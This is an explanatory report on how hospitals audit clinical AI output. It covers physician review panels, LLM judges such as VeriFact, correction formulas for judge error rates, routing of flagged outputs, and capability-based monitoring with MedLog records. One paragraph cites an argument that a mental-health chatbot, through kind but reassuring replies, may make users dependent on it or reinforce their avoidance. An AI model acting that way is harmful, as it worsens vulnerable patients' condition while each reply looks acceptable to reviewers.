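Penda Health's 2025 audit examined the clinicians' work instead of the AI's output. By then, the second version of AI Consult was checking notes in the background and showing a green, yellow or red signal. Researchers from Penda and OpenAI, which funded the study, randomly assigned the tool to half the clinicians at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. The raters did not know which clinicians had used the tool or that the study was about AI.

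The physicians scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as an error. Visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

This design shows whether care improves overall, counting the effects of bad advice that clinicians followed and of dangers that the tool failed to flag. It can't show how often the AI's advice is wrong, and it needs a comparison group, which a hospital loses once everyone has the tool.

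Of the visits, 1,387 each received independent ratings from two physicians. Korom and colleagues gave each of these ratings half the normal weight so that no visit counted twice. The panel produced 7,053 ratings, or about 65 per physician. At an assumed five minutes each, the ratings would take nearly 590 hours.

### When reviewers disagree

Korom and colleagues measured agreement between the double ratings using kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for whether a visit contained an error ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for tests. About half the visits had a treatment error, so two physicians guessing at random would agree about 50% of the time. A kappa of 0.22 means the physicians in the study agreed about 61% of the time, even though they had received training and example ratings.

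This is less of a problem when comparing two groups, because reviewers' random mistakes affect both and usually make a real difference look smaller. It is a bigger problem for an absolute rate, because another panel might have found treatment errors in noticeably more or fewer than half of the visits.

Rare errors are the hardest to measure. If the true error rate is 0.1% and reviewers wrongly flag 2% of sound outputs, they will report a rate of about 2%, and nearly all their flags will be false. In the Kenyan safety review, one evaluator raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. Without those 10, the rate would fall from 2.5% to 1.8%, although that evaluator may have been the most careful.

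A larger sample does not solve this, because more reviews by the same people reflect the same shared habits and only make the estimate look more precise. Having two reviewers for each output and a third to settle disagreements, as Asgari and colleagues did, helps but at least doubles the work. Double-rating a quarter of the visits, as Penda did, takes less work and still shows how much the reviewers disagree.

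### Harm that appears later

Even reviewers who agree perfectly are judging a text, and they usually don't know what happened to the patient afterwards. The later study by Agweyu and colleagues, a randomised trial of AI Consult with 9,691 patients, measured both reviewers' ratings and patient outcomes. Physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits and gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the result favoured the tool but was not significant.

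Better notes may have helped patients too little for the trial to detect. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other. Simulations cited in the paper suggest that detecting a modest difference in such events would require more than 100,000 patients. Recruiting that many at the trial's pace would take over two years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then.

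Auditors can check care against the patient's actual condition without waiting for rare outcomes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) did this in two Nigerian clinics, where on-site physicians examined and treated the same patients as the health workers using the AI. The physicians then compared the health workers' care plans from before and after the AI's feedback, without knowing which was which. The study also included laboratory tests for common conditions, because a blood test can show whether a malaria diagnosis is correct, and someone reading the note can only judge whether it is plausible. The drawback is that a physician has to see every patient in the sample.

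Some harm may not be visible in any single output. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) argue in *Alignment Plausibility* that, over weeks or months, a chatbot used for mental health support may make a user dependent on it, encourage them to keep avoiding what they fear, or reinforce distorted beliefs. For example, a chatbot might reassure an anxious patient every evening that staying at home is fine. Each reply could be kind and reasonable, and a reviewer would have no cause to flag it. Williams and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, but nearly a third of US hospitals had a chatbot for patients in 2025.

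They call for tracking how interactions develop across sessions, which requires a different kind of sample. If a patient has 20 conversations and the hospital reviews a random 10% of all conversations, reviewers will see about two of them, probably weeks apart and mixed with other patients' conversations. The hospital could instead choose 10% of its patients and read all of their conversations in order. The amount of reading would be the same, but the sample would contain far fewer people. With 20 conversations per patient, 1,000 conversations would cover only 50 patients. Even if none of the 50 showed signs of harm, harm could still affect up to 6% of patients.

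## AI models that check clinical AI output

Human reviewers can read only a small sample of what a hospital's AI writes, but an AI judge can read all of it. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges in healthcare, describes a test in which a judge took 22 seconds to grade a summary of a patient's record and physicians took about 10 minutes. At those speeds, 10,000 summaries would take the judge 61 hours and physicians almost 1,700 hours. But a hospital needs to know the judge's sensitivity and specificity to interpret its results.

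### How VeriFact checks a summary

VeriFact, developed at Stanford, checks text about a patient against the patient's record. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model's summary of a hospital stay by a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct.

A language model first splits the summary into single claims, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock." The man's summary contained 30 of them. The model also splits the notes in his record into facts, which the software stores in a database. For each claim, the software retrieves the facts closest to it in wording and meaning, up to 50 in the best version. The model then compares the claim with those facts and labels it supported, not supported (the record contradicts it or backs only part of it) or not addressed (the record doesn't mention it). The software then counts the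 labels.

The judge labelled 27 of the claims about the man supported, two not supported and one not addressed. It rejected the claim about septic shock because the nursing notes recorded that he was intubated for a procedure. The judge writes a reason for each label, which a physician reviewing the draft can check.

Each step can introduce mistakes. In one case the model split a sentence about several tests into separate claims, including one that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, something that test can't show. If the search misses the relevant note, a true claim looks unsupported. Retrieving more facts improved the results, and the improvement had not levelled off at 50 facts. VeriFact also treats the record as the truth, so if clinicians have copied a mistaken diagnosis from note to note, the judge will find it well supported.

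### How well it agrees with clinicians

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labelled statements from the summaries of 100 patients in a Boston hospital's database of intensive care records. Each patient had two summaries, one written by AI and one by the original clinician. Three of the clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the standard. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. At that rate, a clinician would need about 75 minutes to check a summary with 30 statements.

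The final study appeared in *NEJM AI*. Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* reports that VeriFact agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5%. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released the 13,070 statements with all their labels in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, so other teams can test newer judges on them.

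The 2025 paper's more detailed results suggest that the judge and the clinicians are about equal. The judge scored 88.8% on single claims in AI-written summaries, close to the clinicians' 88.5% on single claims. The headline figures make the judge look better because they compare the clinicians' score with the judge's 92.7% on whole sentences.

Even that comparison favours the judge, because the researchers compared it with a majority vote but compared clinicians with one another, and a majority vote contains fewer mistakes than one person's labels. Two clinicians who are each correct 94% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, will agree only about 89% of the time. A typical clinician may therefore have matched the majority vote on roughly 94% of single claims.

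Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well a judge finds errors. If 90% of claims are supported, as in the man's summary, a judge that labels everything "supported" will agree with clinicians 90% of the time without finding any errors.

Clinicians often disagree about errors. Three clinicians labelled individual claims in AI-written summaries, and on claims that at least one of them had labelled "not supported", agreement between pairs of clinicians fell to 34%. That is about the same as if they had split two to one on every such claim, since one pair in three would then agree. Part of the disagreement was probably about which of the two negative labels to use.

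VeriFact did worse on summaries that clinicians wrote, with 79.2% agreement on single claims even after the researchers merged the negative labels. The clinicians knew things that were not in the available notes, such as what a patient had said at the bedside. A hospital should therefore run such a check before a clinician edits the draft, because a check run afterwards will flag much of what the clinician has correctly added.

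### Stanford's version for ChatEHR

Stanford measured errors in ChatEHR's summaries with a judge adapted from VeriFact, and Shah and colleagues describe this judge in an appendix. It splits the summary and the record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters (roughly 80 words) rather than into single claims. For each piece of the summary, it retrieves up to 200 similar pieces of the record. Gemini 2.5 Pro then decides whether the record supports every clinically relevant fact in the piece and gives a reason in one or two sentences. The judge uses a second set of instructions to sort the unsupported facts named in those reasons into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

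This probably requires fewer calls to the judge, but it makes the count less certain. Some errors may go uncounted because a piece with four errors gets the same short explanation as a piece with one. A sensible inference can also count as an error because, under the instructions, a fact is unsupported if inferring it from the record requires outside medical knowledge.

Shah and colleagues publish no sensitivity or specificity for this version. VeriFact's figures don't apply to it, because the units, the search and the judge are all different. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of true claims, it would report an average of 1.5 unsupported claims in summaries of 30 true claims. ChatEHR's measured average was 2.33. Staff who reviewed errors from the pilot did find recognisable types of mistake, but without the judge's specificity nobody can tell how many of the 2.33 are truly unsupported.

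### Finding omissions

VeriFact checks only what a summary states, so, like the ChatEHR audit, it cannot find omissions. Checking whether every fact in the record appears in the summary would not work either, because a good summary omits most of the record. To find omissions, someone has to decide which facts the summary must contain.

In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) asked senior physicians to choose three facts that the discharge summary for each of 30 Stanford inpatients had to include, such as a new diagnosis or a forthcoming appointment to remove a skin cancer. Ten language models then voted on whether each of 60 AI-written summaries, two per patient, contained each fact chosen for that patient. Seven physicians checked the same summaries, and their majority vote was the standard for judging the models' votes.

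The study measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance. For summaries from a system based on GPT-4o, the ten models' verdict had a kappa of 0.81, while a single physician averaged 0.67 against the other six. For a system based on DeepSeek-R1, the models scored 0.75 and a physician about 0.73. The study had only 30 patients, so the confidence intervals are wide (0.66 to 0.92 for the models' best result). It shows that the models did about as well as one physician, but not that they did better. No single model did as well as the group, although a cheaper group of three also met the study's standard.

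The results also show that a check for unsupported claims can miss many omitted facts. With one simple prompt, GPT-4o, now an old model, included only 48% of the facts that physicians considered essential. A process that went through the notes one by one raised this to 65%.

The method finds only omissions that someone has thought to list. For a fixed task, a hospital could write one general list, covering items such as allergies, blood thinners and pending test results. Open chat would need a new list for each kind of request. Grolleau and colleagues plan a pilot in which clinicians name a few critical facts about their own patient and the models check whether the draft includes them. Naming these facts first would also make clinicians think about the patient before they read a fluent draft.

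### Other tests of automated judges

The 22-second grading time comes from a study by Croxford and colleagues, in which OpenAI's o3-mini graded summaries on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. According to *Artificial Authority*, o3-mini's agreement with clinicians was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.85. Adding examples of graded summaries to the instructions made GPT-4o and some other judges worse at grading. A hospital therefore needs to retest its judge even after a change that looks like an improvement.

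The evidence on medical advice is thinner. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) compared two models with three human experts at checking AI answers to a 23-year-old woman who asked whether retinoids were a safe treatment for her acne. The models came close to the experts' accuracy, but Ryan and colleagues concluded that experts need to do additional checks. The comparison used a single scenario, which is not enough to validate an AI judge for the hundreds of tasks in a tool like ChatEHR.

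### Correcting the judge's count

If an AI judge flags 8% of a hospital's outputs, that figure is not the error rate, because some flags are false alarms and the judge misses some errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects for both with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the formula the classic way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test.

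The judge flags real errors at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and sound outputs at a rate of 1 − specificity. If e is the true error rate, then

share flagged = sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives

e = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the true error rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. In 1,000 outputs, the judge's results would look like this:

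| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Sound outputs | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The judge's raw error count is twice the true number because it includes 48 false alarms and leaves out 8 real errors. If more than 20% of outputs were faulty, the same judge would undercount errors.

When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. The same 8% flag rate would imply a true error rate of 6.5% if specificity were 97%, but 1.4% if it were 93%.

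The hospital has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity by having people grade some of the same outputs, a process called calibration. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty calibration adds. If people grade 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs for calibration and the judge then grades 1,000 new ones, the interval for the 4% estimate runs from 0% to about 9%. Calibrating with more sound outputs and fewer faulty ones would narrow the interval, because most of its width comes from uncertainty about specificity.

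People could estimate the error rate more precisely by grading 200 random outputs and ignoring the judge. If they found 8 errors, the interval would be 2.0% to 7.7%. A judge may therefore not be worth the trouble for a single estimate.

The judge is better suited to detecting changes in the error rate. If the true error rate doubles from 4% to 8%, the share of outputs it flags rises from 8% to 11%. Among 10,000 outputs a month, that is 1,100 flags instead of 800, far more than chance would explain. The increase would probably be clear within about a week, whereas the monthly audit of 100 summaries described earlier would take about three months to detect it. This works even if the hospital is unsure of the exact error rate, as long as the judge has not changed.

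Human grades and the judge's flags can also be combined. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a method, PPI++, that starts with the error rate in a sample graded by people and adjusts it if the judge flags a different share of the sample than of all outputs. Suppose people find errors in 5% of their sample, and the judge flags 9% of the sample but only 8% of all outputs. The sample was probably a little worse than average, so the estimate moves down, to about 4.6% for the judge in the example. If the judge reads all 10,000 outputs, using its flags improves the estimate about as much as 40% more human grading would.

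### Sending flagged outputs to people

A judge can also select which outputs people read. In the example, reviewers would read the 80 flagged outputs instead of all 1,000. At five minutes each, that would take less than 7 hours instead of 83.

The number of errors fixed still depends on how well people judge the flagged cases. Reviewers who recognise every error among them will fix 32 of the 40. If they catch only a third, as the physicians in the MedStar experiment did, they will fix about 11. The same reviewers would fix about 13 if they read all 1,000 outputs, so routing saves 92% of the work but loses two or three corrections.

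Reviewers may well catch more than a third of the errors in the flagged cases. Four in ten of these cases contain an error, compared with one in 25 overall, which should make it easier to stay alert. The judge can also mark the suspicious sentence. But six in ten flags are false alarms, and busy reviewers may start to dismiss the flags.

A hospital can miss fewer errors by making the judge stricter, but this creates more work. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, the judge would catch 38 of the 40 errors and flag 230 outputs, of which 17% would be faulty.

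Nobody checks the 920 outputs that the judge passes, and 8 of them are faulty. If clinicians assume that an unflagged draft is safe, they may read these outputs even less carefully than before. The hospital therefore also needs to audit a random sample of them. Reviewers would have to read about 300 passed outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty one. That is nearly four times as many as the judge flagged, although they could spread the work over several months.

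Some software corrects flagged statements without involving a person. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that splits an answer into individual claims, compares each with retrieved medical text and rewrites those it finds false, repeating the process up to three times. This saves more labour, but a false alarm can turn a correct statement into a wrong one. A hospital using such a system should log the original flags, because a rise in first-draft errors could otherwise go unnoticed.

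### Flagging cases where models disagree

VeriFact needs a record to check against. For other tasks, disagreement between models can serve as a warning. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025), Fang, Johnston and colleagues tested this idea at Stanford on a commercial model that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. They trained five other models for the same task and counted how many agreed with the commercial model on each of 2,919 scans.

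| | All five agreed | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model was right | 1,479 | 848 |
| Commercial model was wrong | 138 | 454 |

If radiologists rechecked every scan on which any model disagreed, they would review 45% of the scans, including 77% of those the commercial model got wrong. To reduce rechecking, the researchers chose stricter thresholds. When the commercial model reported bleeding, they flagged the result as doubtful if no more than two of the five models agreed. When it reported no bleeding, they flagged the result only if none agreed.

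When the commercial model reported a bleed, the gain in accuracy from the warnings clearly outweighed the false alarms. Whether this was also true for scans it reported as clear depended on how common bleeding was. When 5% of patients had a bleed, the model was already right about 98% of the scans it reported as clear, so the warnings could improve its accuracy by only 0.41%, while 1.4% of cases were false alarms. A warning threshold that helps in the emergency department may therefore cause too many false alarms in an outpatient clinic, where bleeding is less common.

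Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, add that the monitor's performance varied by gender, age and race, probably in part because some groups were underrepresented in the training data. They want policymakers to consider requiring suppliers to make this kind of monitoring possible.

The method is hard to extend to general-purpose models. The five monitoring models learned from up to 18,370 labelled scans to answer one yes-or-no question, and no hospital could collect labels and train models for every request in an open chat. Two acceptable summaries can also differ in wording and content. It is more practical to ask several general-purpose models a narrow question about the same text, as Grolleau and colleagues did with their required facts.

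### Google's proposal to combine methods

In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (November 2026), Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues proposed using automated judges alongside benchmarks and experts. Benchmarks, such as multiple-choice medical exams, have fixed answers, so they are easy to rerun but unlike real clinical work. Judges, which Google calls autoraters, grade large numbers of free-text answers against written criteria. Experts grade far fewer answers, but their grades show whether the judges are reliable. Experts also try to provoke failures.

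The proposal applies all three methods from a model's development through its use in hospitals, and each evaluation covers accuracy, safety and usefulness. To decide what to test, developers describe the user's task step by step. For a clinician drafting a discharge summary, the main risk is an inaccurate record, and a missed allergy is a separate safety risk. The proposal lists such critical omissions as a separate measure.

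It also includes routing, in which several independent AI checks would automatically clear low-risk outputs and send uncertain or high-risk ones to clinicians. In the worked example, clearing outputs is more dangerous than sending them to clinicians, because the 8 missed errors are among the cleared outputs.

The division of labour is sensible, but the paper reports no results from a hospital that has adopted it, and nearly all its authors work for Google. The paper deliberately leaves clinical and development teams to set pass marks for each use, so a hospital that follows it still has to decide how many missed errors it will accept. The expert grades are also an imprecise standard, since the paper notes that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more.

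### Can one model be trusted to check another?

Critics of automated judges worry that models share blind spots. The radiology results support this, because all five monitoring models repeated 23% of the commercial model's errors. If the five had made mistakes independently, they would all have missed that many only if each caught about a quarter of the errors. Many of the shared errors involved an extremely subtle bleed or something on the scan that closely resembled one, so adding more models of the same kind might not have helped much.

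The same problem limits the benefit of a second judge. Two judges that each catch 80% of errors will both miss only 4% of them if their misses are independent, but up to 20% if they tend to miss the same errors.

Judges also tend to give higher scores to longer answers, and may do the same for text from models like themselves. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend a judge from a different model family. In the 2025 version of VeriFact, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. Its agreement with clinicians was still high, but the study did not test other judges, so it can't show whether using one model for all three steps made a difference.

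Finally, a supplier may update the judge. If an update lowered its specificity from 95% to 93% while the true error rate stayed at 4%, the share of flagged outputs would rise from 8% to 9.9%. A hospital still using the old specificity would calculate an error rate of 6.6% and might spend weeks looking for a fault in the model that writes the summaries.

Experts can measure much of this by periodically calibrating the judge. After an update, the hospital can rerun the judge on stored outputs that experts have graded. This takes little extra work because the expert grades can be reused, and Fiedler notes that published guidance for developers already recommends it. To test whether the judge favours one model's outputs, experts can grade outputs from two models and compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each.

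The hospital also has to recalibrate the judge when it changes the model that writes the text. Fiedler tested two judges on answers to biology exam questions and calculated the denominator of the correction formula for each, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This denominator was 0.75 in the worked example. For the judge Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Dividing by 0.09 makes any calibration error about eleven times larger. In his most severe case, using one calibration for both models made the better one appear worse, with a confidence interval that appeared to rule out the true result.

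The other judge, Gemma 4, also did much worse on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's, so a preference for related models can't be the whole explanation.

Calibration is accurate only if the experts' grades are. If reviewers grade the 1,000 outputs in the worked example but notice only a third of the 40 errors, they will label about 27 faulty outputs as sound. The judge will correctly flag about 21 of these, but the hospital will count them as false alarms and estimate the judge's specificity at 93% instead of 95%. The corrected error rate will then be 1.3%, the same rate the reviewers found, instead of the true 4%.

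A second expert could recheck the roughly 69 outputs that the judge flagged and the reviewers passed. At five minutes each, this would take less than six hours and could catch up to 21 of the 27 missed errors. The rest would go undetected because both the reviewers and the judge missed them.

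## Monitoring capabilities instead of tasks

An audit or a calibrated judge normally covers one task, but clinicians may use a general-purpose model for hundreds. Reviewing 200 outputs for each of ChatEHR's 849 task types would require experts to grade 169,800 outputs, which would take about 14,150 hours at five minutes each. Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring capabilities instead, and list seven that clinical tasks draw on. A hospital would group all the tasks that use the same model for the same function, such as summarising, and combine their results. Reviewing 200 outputs for each of the seven capabilities would take about 117 hours.

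### What the hospital would measure

The proposal sorts capabilities into three families, the third of which contains functions that check or restrain the others.

| Family | Capabilities | Example uses |
|---|---|---|
| Content transformation | Summarising, extracting information, classifying, simplifying, translating | Discharge summaries, billing codes, sorting patients' messages, plain-language consent forms |
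| Clinical knowledge | Clinical reasoning, retrieving information | Decision support, literature searches |
| Governance | Checking facts and professional standards, refusing unsafe requests, detecting inappropriate language | Automated judges, safety filters |

A task can draw on more than one capability. An appeal to an insurer, for example, needs both summarising and clinical reasoning. Automated judges are also on the list, so a hospital that uses one would have to monitor it too.

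For each capability, the hospital would track up to nine dimensions of performance.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example metric |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Factual errors and unsupported claims | Errors that an expert finds in sampled outputs |
| Reasoning | Whether the logic is clinically sound | Score on a medical reasoning benchmark |
| Style | Clarity and tone | Automated readability score |
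| Sycophancy and refusal | Whether the model agrees too readily or answers unsafe requests | Score on a sycophancy benchmark |
| Robustness | Stability when prompts or data quality change | Length of the inputs |
| Equity | Differences between patient groups or specialties | Any other metric, split by group |
| User preference | Whether clinicians keep the output | Share of drafts accepted, amount of editing |
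| Toxicity | Stigmatising or otherwise inappropriate language | An automated judge's rating |
| Process | Cost, energy and time | Response time per query |

Some of these metrics are easy to collect but measure quality only indirectly. A sudden change in response time may indicate that the supplier has altered the model, but it doesn't show whether the answers have got worse. The acceptance rate can be misleading, since the physicians in the MedStar simulation found the drafts helpful but sent most of the faulty ones with the error still in them.

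The monitoring has two tiers. Automated judges and other automated metrics screen outputs frequently and at low cost, and people review the flagged cases. Experts also check the judges from time to time. Kellogg and colleagues suggest a "lite" version for hospitals with fewer resources, in which staff manually review a simple sample of summaries and monitor the main safety filters.

### One fault in three tasks

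The paper illustrates the benefit with a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from recorded visits and write discharge instructions for patients. The model omits information in all three tasks, but too rarely in any one to suggest a pattern. The hospital combines the results and finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It then adds a step that shortens the input for all three tasks.

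The same hospital also finds that a rare word fragment, repeated many times in one patient's notes, makes the model produce biased language. Staff reproduce the fault in simulations and filter the input for every summarising task.

The paper gives no error counts for this hospital and no data from a real one, so the following examples use invented numbers to show how much pooling might help. In the first, reviewers check 200 outputs from each of three tasks. They expect errors in 1% of outputs but find them in 2% because the actual rate has doubled. In the second, the hospital has ten such tasks, and the error rate rises in only one, to 3%. The last column shows how likely reviewers would be to find at least as many errors as they did if the true rate were still 1%.

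| | Outputs reviewed | Errors expected | Errors found | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three tasks, all at 2% | 200 | 2 | 4 | 14% |
| All three together | 600 | 6 | 12 | 2% |
| The one task in ten at 3% | 200 | 2 | 6 | 2% |
| All ten together | 2,000 | 20 | 24 | 21% |

With three tasks, four errors in any one of them could easily be bad luck, but 12 across all three probably aren't. With ten tasks, six errors in one of them deserve an investigation, but a hospital that looked only at the total of 24 across all ten would see nothing unusual.

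The table slightly overstates the benefit of pooling, because a hospital that watches three tasks separately has three chances to notice a problem. For a fairer comparison, we can set the alarms so that either approach gives a false alarm less than 5% of the time. With three tasks, a separate alarm then goes off at 6 errors in any one task, and the pooled alarm at 11 errors in total. If the error rate doubles in all three tasks, at least one separate alarm goes off about 51% of the time, and the pooled alarm about 65%.

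For ten tasks, the thresholds are 7 errors in one task or 29 in the pool. If one task's error rate rises to 3%, its own alarm goes off about 39% of the time and the pooled alarm about 18%. A hospital can run both kinds of alarm but will have more false alarms to investigate.

The pooled error rate can also rise when no task has got worse. Suppose 4% of discharge summaries and 1% of nursing handoffs normally contain an error. If discharge summaries go from half of the sample to three-quarters, the pooled rate rises from 2.5% to 3.25%. To account for the change in mix, the hospital can add up the expected number of errors for each task.

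In the hypothetical hospital, long inputs are the real cause of the problem, so sorting the outputs by input length would work better than pooling them all. Suppose 20 of the 200 inputs in each task are long, and each task has two errors among those 20. At the usual 1% error rate, the chance of at least two errors in 20 inputs is about 2%, so a single task gives as strong a signal as the whole pool did. Across the three tasks, the chance of at least six errors in 60 long inputs is about 3 in 100,000. But staff have to think of sorting by length, and the hospital has to have recorded the lengths. If staff try 50 ways of sorting the outputs, about one will produce a result at the 2% level by chance.

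### Do tasks with the same capability fail together?

Pooling is useful mainly if tasks that share a capability also tend to share faults. Duke acted on that possibility when it extended its ban on dose calculations from discharge summaries to every Scout task. This was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that the other tasks had the same fault.

Stanford's early pilots are evidence against the assumption. A much higher proportion of the clinic summaries than of the nursing-shift summaries were usable, so an average for "summarising" would not have described either task accurately.

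The University of California San Diego's hospitals used a language model to answer 17 questions about patients' records for a report on sepsis care. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,766 model calls and compared the answers when the software asked the same question about the same patient more than once. On average, 95.4% of pairs of answers agreed. Agreement was 100% for pregnancy status but 86.4% for identifying an infection.

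Consistency varied even between similar questions. The model was 98.9% consistent when it extracted where a patient went after leaving hospital, but 90.0% consistent when it decided whether a note meant the patient had already left. Most of these questions would probably count as extracting information, so a single average for that capability would hide the harder ones. However, the study measured consistency rather than accuracy, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

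Other guidance still considers individual uses. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) separates the evaluation of capabilities, which uses benchmarks, from the evaluation of clinical applications, which uses methods such as human review and clinical trials. NHS England's *Draft LLM Evaluation and Monitoring Framework v0.2.2* is a prototype and not official policy. It includes the question of whether a model is still doing what it was designed for, which a hospital can't answer with an average across unrelated summaries.

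Monitoring capabilities is harder in open chat because software has to work out which capability each request uses. When Stanford tried this for ChatEHR, clinicians often disagreed with the labels.

### Limits the proposal acknowledges

Kellogg and colleagues call their list of capabilities preliminary and expect it to grow. When a model gains a new capability, automated metrics for it will lag behind, so people will have to do more of the checking at first.

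Even for established capabilities, many dimensions lack an automated metric that reliably matches human judgement. The hospital therefore needs experts to label outputs so that it can validate its metrics, which limits how quickly it can add new metrics. At five minutes per output, grading 100 outputs for each of the seven clinical capabilities would take about 58 hours. The proposal is to monitor each model separately, so a hospital with three models would need about 175 hours, and more whenever it had to recalibrate.

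The automated tier also needs computing power and specialist staff to run judges across many capabilities, and some hospitals can't afford them. The paper suggests that regulators, insurers and industry should support shared infrastructure.

Even when tasks share a fault, the same fix may not work for all of them. The supplier controls the model itself, but sometimes the fault is in the hospital's own software, such as the search that selects notes for the model. Kellogg and colleagues recommend keeping example inputs from every workflow, so that staff can confirm which tasks have the fault and whether the fix works. Some testing of individual tasks therefore remains necessary.

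They also accept that very high-risk uses need their own monitoring, such as a model that recommends treatment without a person reviewing its output. They expect such uses to be a minority but leave each organisation to set the threshold. The calculation with ten tasks supports this exception, because a hospital could miss errors in chemotherapy doses if it averaged them with errors in appointment letters.

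Another drawback is that a central team will probably respond more slowly to what any one department needs, although it is more likely to notice a fault that affects several departments.

### MedLog, a common record of AI use

A hospital needs a record of each use of AI to group errors by model, capability or input length. The VA had no such records for its chat tools. MedLog is a proposed standard for these records. Noori and colleagues modelled it on syslog, the standard that lets different computers send event messages to one central log. Each time software calls an AI model, MedLog creates a record with nine fields. The table shows what the fields might contain for the patient on warfarin from the start of this report.

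| Field | Example for her discharge summary |
|---|---|
| Header | Time, record number and MedLog version |
| Model | Name and exact version of the model |
| User | The physician who asked for the summary and the software that sent the request |
| Target | The patient |
| Inputs | The instructions and notes sent to the model |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Passages the software retrieved, estimates of confidence |
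| Outputs | The draft summary |
| Outcomes | A bleed two weeks later |
| Feedback | The physician's comment that the dose was wrong |

Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification (0.0.1)* lets the software send the model, user, target and inputs when a run begins, and add the output, outcomes and feedback later in separate messages. Shared identifiers connect the messages, so staff could link the bleed to the summary weeks later. The link wouldn't prove that the summary caused the bleed.

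Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026) describes four pilots in the US, Switzerland and Vietnam. Only the San Diego pilot used a language model, but the others show what such records can reveal. An intensive care unit in Bern logged a model that predicts circulatory failure. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the model's average risk score was 0.18 when their last laboratory measurement was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could have been reassured by the low score, even though the model had old data.

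The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York logged almost three million predictions that a model made about whether patients would miss an appointment. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss theirs, but 58.5% did. Only 0.07% of the predictions were for evenings, so this error had almost no effect on the overall figures.

Both models predict events that the hospital can later observe. A log of AI-written summaries would include every faulty one, but a person or an AI judge would still have to recognise the fault. Noori and colleagues call for further work to demonstrate MedLog on generative systems.

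### Combining records from several hospitals

Many hospitals use the same few models, so Kellogg and colleagues want them to monitor those models together. They propose adding a capability label to each MedLog record and sharing errors and solutions through a "monitoring commons".

Sharing review across hospitals could help most with rare errors. One hospital would need 2,500 hours of reading to have a good chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 error, but 50 hospitals could split that into 50 hours each. They would have to use the same version of the model and agree on what counts as an error, which is difficult even for two physicians reading the same note. Each hospital would also still need to check its own results for local faults, because each writes its own instructions and connects the model to its own data.

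Noori and colleagues describe two ways to share the evidence. Hospitals could remove identifying details and send their records to a common database, as drug regulators already do with reports of side effects. Or each hospital could analyse its records locally and share only totals. Totals are enough to estimate an error rate, but someone looking for the cause of 12 faulty summaries will usually want to read them. The four MedLog pilots used different models for different jobs, so they can't show how well either method would work for one widely used model.

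The privacy risk begins inside the hospital. A full MedLog record identifies the patient and includes the clinician's question, the model's output and sometimes what the clinician did next. The hospital therefore has a second store of sensitive data to protect, which Noori and colleagues estimate could grow by gigabytes to terabytes a day. Storing a reference to each note instead of a copy reduces the risk, but the reference must then lead to the version of the note that the model received.

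Hospitals could also keep detailed records for only some uses. But if they mainly record cases that already look risky, they may miss faults that develop slowly in routine work.

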